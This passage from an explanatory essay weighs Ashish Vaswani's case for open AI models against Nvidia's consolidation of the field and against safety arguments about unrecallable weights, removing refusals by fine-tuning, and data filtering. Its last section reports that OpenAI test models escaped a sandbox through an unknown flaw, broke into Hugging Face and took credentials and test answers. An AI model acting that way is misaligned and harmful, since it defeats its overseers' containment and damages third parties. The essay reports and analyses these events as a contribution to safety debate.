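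In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a licence to the model-building software of Poolside, an AI coding startup, and to hire 109 of its staff for Nemotron, according to Open Source For You's *Nvidia Signs US$7 Billion Licensing Deal With AI Startup Poolside* (2026). The licence fee was more than 90 times what Essential AI had ever raised. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* compared the deal with earlier deals in which Nvidia licensed technology from the chip companies Groq and Enfabrica and hired their leaders.

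The Financial Times reported that by October Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection AI, another American startup working on open models, or to invest more in it. An acqui-hire could give Nvidia the staff and technology without a lengthy official review, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*. Nvidia's recruitment may produce better American open models, but it also leaves fewer independent groups to make them. Essential AI had been one of the few such groups, and Vaswani wanted the country to have more of them.

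### Nemotron 4

Nvidia was already a large producer of open models when the Essential AI team reportedly arrived. In March 2026 Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition, whose members would help develop a shared open model on its cloud service. NVIDIA (2026) listed Mistral AI from France, Sarvam from India and American companies such as Reflection AI among the founding members, but not Essential AI. On 4 June Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra.

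On 1 December Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 at a conference in Washington. It will come in three sizes: Super for AI agents that work for long periods, Ultra for more complex tasks, and Lightning for cheap, routine ones. Nvidia expects to release Super in early 2027, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (杨, 2026). So although Martindale wrote that the model "debuts", nobody outside the project could download it yet. Nvidia promises that Super will process text up to five times as fast while matching the accuracy of frontier models. Outsiders can test these claims once they have the weights.

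Goldman's report connects Vaswani with Nemotron in general, but whether he has worked on Nemotron 4 is not public. Nvidia also had its coalition partners and the Poolside engineers for that project.

Nvidia's reasons for Nemotron sound much like Vaswani's. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice-president, called open models essential to American leadership, and Nvidia presented its December releases as a way to advance that leadership. Nvidia also intends customers to adapt the models with its training datasets and tools. If those datasets include most of the data used to train Nemotron 4, the model will be more open than Rnj-1 was.

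### Hugging Face and control of the supply

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where Essential AI and most other developers publish their open models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang (2026) put the price at $12.93 billion and wrote that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. He promised that the site would keep supporting every model builder and competing hardware, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required". According to DW, Hugging Face's co-founder Clem Delangue told CNBC that he meant to run a neutral platform within Nvidia.

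Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to keep open models plentiful. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) quoted an analyst named Ellerbroek, who explained that if competition makes models and cloud computing cheaper, more of the money in AI goes to chipmakers, above all Nvidia. This solves the problem that Essential AI's licensing plan left open, because Nvidia can afford to give a model away if people need chips to run it. Its support for open models is likely to last as long as that remains true.

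The same interest could lead Nvidia to favour its own chips. Fortune (2026) described a debate over whether the purchase would subtly steer the open-source world toward them. If models on Hugging Face were easiest to launch on Nvidia hardware, developers would probably design for that hardware first, and AMD's customers would get slower or less reliable versions.

Nvidia's releases help reduce the inequality in AI capabilities that worried Vaswani in 2025, because a company that downloads Nemotron does not have to train a model from scratch, and Nvidia cannot take the weights back. The releases do much less to change who decides what gets developed next. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will dominate the supply of AI chips, develop a leading family of American open models and own the main site for distributing open models. Users would have plenty of open models but would depend on Nvidia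 for much of what they need to find and run them.

Reuters reported in October that the US Justice Department had been asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would give it control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Officials are also looking at the Groq deal and whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so Hugging Face was still independent in December 2026.

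## How his case fares in the debate over open release and safety

Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face raises the question of who should control the supply of open models. Whether companies should release their most capable models at all is a separate dispute, and Vaswani has said little about it in public. He wanted outsiders to be able to inspect frontier models, which could help them find dangers, but he has not set out a detailed view on misuse, on people losing control of AI systems, or on the tests a developer should run before publishing weights. Essential AI's warnings about Rnj-1 concerned everyday reliability. His public statements are compatible with many views on safety, so the safety arguments for and against his position have to come from other people.

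### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it has no such control over the copies people download. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by some 30 governments, that nobody can roll back all the existing copies of a model.

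Safeguards inside the model don't solve the problem. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned the relevant knowledge, and that knowledge mostly stays in place. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with a little more training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred training steps or fewer can consistently undo existing protections. By comparison, Rnj-1's pretraining took more than 460,000 steps of 18 million tokens each.

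Defenders of open release reply that the important quantity is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Keeping Rnj-1 private would probably have prevented very little. When Essential AI published it, someone planning serious harm could already download DeepSeek's far larger R1 and run it on rented servers.

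The same reasoning is much less reassuring when applied to the open frontier models Vaswani called for. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to trail closed ones by six to twelve months. An open release that closed this gap would give everyone abilities previously available only behind a company's safeguards. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, raised this problem with a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he asked whether models that can help discover drugs should be open-source if they might also help someone make an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon.

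Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, which shifts with every release. If each open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can pass a test of marginal risk while the total danger grows a great deal. A developer could lower the risk by waiting until closed models of similar ability had been in use for some time, so that defenders could prepare, but this would keep open models permanently behind closed ones.

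Openness also lets outsiders look for faults. AVID (2026), a public database of AI failures, published results from an automated scanner that tested Rnj-1 Instruct. The model passed all 256 attempts in a test of how it continues text that leads towards contentious terms. It passed only two of six in a test for deadnaming (calling transgender people by names they no longer use), though six attempts are too few to conclude much. The database lists the hosting company Together AI as the model's deployer, so the scanner probably used a hosted copy. Outsiders can test closed models in the same way, but they need the weights for deeper work, such as retraining a model to see whether its safeguards last. If they find a serious fault in an open model, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

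### Publishing methods and the pace of progress

Vaswani wanted companies to share training methods as well as weights. A better method helps every developer who reads about it, including careless ones. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed a large part of recent capability gains to better algorithms, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

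That ceiling is about 220 times the computation Essential AI used for all of Rnj-1's training, so hardware still explains part of the difference between Anthropic and Essential AI. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that McCandlish called computing power an important foundation of AI research. But his account suggests that a rival with Anthropic's methods could get much further with the chips it already has.

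In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, thought these figures were bad news for plans to govern AI by monitoring large computing clusters. At least one such plan treats algorithms as safe to publish, on the assumption that inspectors would know about every cluster big enough to exploit them. Performing 10²⁶ operations would still take 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 97 days, at a realistic rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip. But each published improvement lowers the number of chips required and makes the monitoring harder.

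Regulators who define powerful models by their training computation have the same difficulty. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point in a California law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, according to IT之家. Rnj-1's training used far less computation than either threshold. Nvidia was reportedly planning a trillion-parameter model, which would fall between the two thresholds at roughly 5 × 10²⁵ operations if it used every parameter. The lower threshold could therefore cover a large open model but not releases like Rnj-1.

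Anthropic's dealings with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, are further evidence that methods are valuable to competitors. The company gave METR access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would have commercial reasons to hide such information even if it had no safety concerns, but either way it evidently expected that rivals could use it.

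Vaswani and his critics agree that secrecy slows everyone's progress. He complained about this, while people who think AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up would welcome a slowdown.

Secrecy has not slowed the leading companies, however. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarised METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He also reported METR's view that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. If so, companies with strong unreleased models can use them to develop better methods, keep those methods private and move further ahead. Publishing would spread the gains among more developers, but it might also let each of them use AI to accelerate its own research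 in the same way.

The strength of his case therefore depends largely on which danger seems worse. Secrecy limits the number of organisations that can build a dangerous system, which matters most to someone who fears many careless or malicious developers. It offers little protection against a few powerful companies making mistakes that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public lacks a view of what happens inside these companies.

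Companies can relieve some of that problem by publishing measurements while keeping their methods private. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed how the company's pretraining loss had changed over time. Developers calculate loss, and a related measure called perplexity, from the probabilities a model gives to real text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

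Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model gave to the first and second tokens before seeing each one, and N is the number of tokens in the test. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki accepted that competitors could use the figures to see where OpenAI stood, but thought that shared safety measures were too urgent to wait. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own curve. Such disclosures help outsiders follow the pace of development, but they would hardly help a startup train a model, so they meet only a small part of Vaswani's request.

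Pretraining also explains only part of the progress in open models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models released at different times. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress thus came from outside pretraining, mainly from later training. This is compatible with Vaswani's hypothesis that reinforcement learning amplifies what pretraining supplies, because developers may have become better at amplifying it. But it suggests that a company could publish all its pretraining research and still keep much of its advantage. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models.

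### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Open research on pretraining can also make open models safer. O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learns hazardous material. An attacker cannot use a few hundred training steps to recover knowledge the model never had.

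They studied biological threats, using harmless related knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. Their filter had two stages. A simple program first looked for terms from a list, and about 91.6% of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to need further checks. A small language model, used as a classifier, then judged which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier accounted for less than 1% of the computation used in training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged.

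The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. By the 6nt rule, each run took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, an eighteenth of the number used to pretrain Rnj-1. The standard multiple-choice test of the hazardous subject was easy to game, since choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and also prepared a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and they showed no noticeable loss of general ability.

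O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing protections. One of those protections, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, but did not affect the filtered models.

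The protection has limits. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined group could continue for longer. Good training text may be harder to get than computing time, as the dataset used in the test had cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped in that case, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both extra training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can search for a passage can also read it without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker for a more capable model, which could explain the passage and use it to make a plan.

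The experiments covered one subject and used small, fairly weak models that could not hold a conversation. Other studies suggest that filtering does not reliably prevent behaviour such as toxic language, which needs no precise knowledge. Filtering might also be a poor fit for a coding model like Rnj-1, because breaking into software takes many of the same skills as repairing it.

Even so, the study supports Vaswani's argument that others should be able to inspect and build on pretraining research. Several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their own data, but none said precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code so that others could test the method, but withheld their dataset of filtered text as a precaution. Essential AI's labelled web collection could help with a first round of filtering, since a query that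 selects pages on a subject can also be used to exclude them. The collection could also help someone gather the pages a filter is meant to remove.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face and took internal data and login credentials. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment and reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then broke in and took them.

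Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

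Two days after OpenAI's announcement, AMD's chief executive Lisa Su defended open-source AI at an event for the company's new hardware. Herrera (2026), in *AMD's Lisa Su defends open-source AI following Hugging Face security breach*, quotes her as saying it gave people "a level of transparency and control". AMD sells chips that run open models, so it had a commercial interest in the argument. Hugging Face's Clem Delangue, whose business also depends on open models, said AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively".

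The breach does support their argument that open models help defenders. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its models for security work, which may prevent another refusal. But an investigator who uses a hosted model still has to send sensitive data to another company. The incident also shows that closed weights don't guarantee safety, because OpenAI had full control of the models when they escaped.

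The case for releasing equally capable models is weaker. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals, which anyone could do to an open-weight model by training it further. After the breach, the company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. It could not have done this if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights. Vamsi Boppana, who leads AI at AMD, told Herrera that open-source developers could build in guardrails and certify their own models without government regulation. Users would learn little from certification about a copy that someone had later altered.

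Openness about the incident itself is much easier to defend. Fortune reported that AI executives pressed OpenAI for more detail on how the attack had happened, and the company promised a technical report. Other developers could use the report's findings to improve their own tests without getting a copy of the model.

According to Herrera, the White House was then considering a ban on foreign open-source software. A ban might have left Hugging Face without GLM-5.2 and needing a similarly capable American open model. Vaswani had asked for more models of that kind, but a model that can reconstruct a large cyberattack could probably also help someone carry one out.
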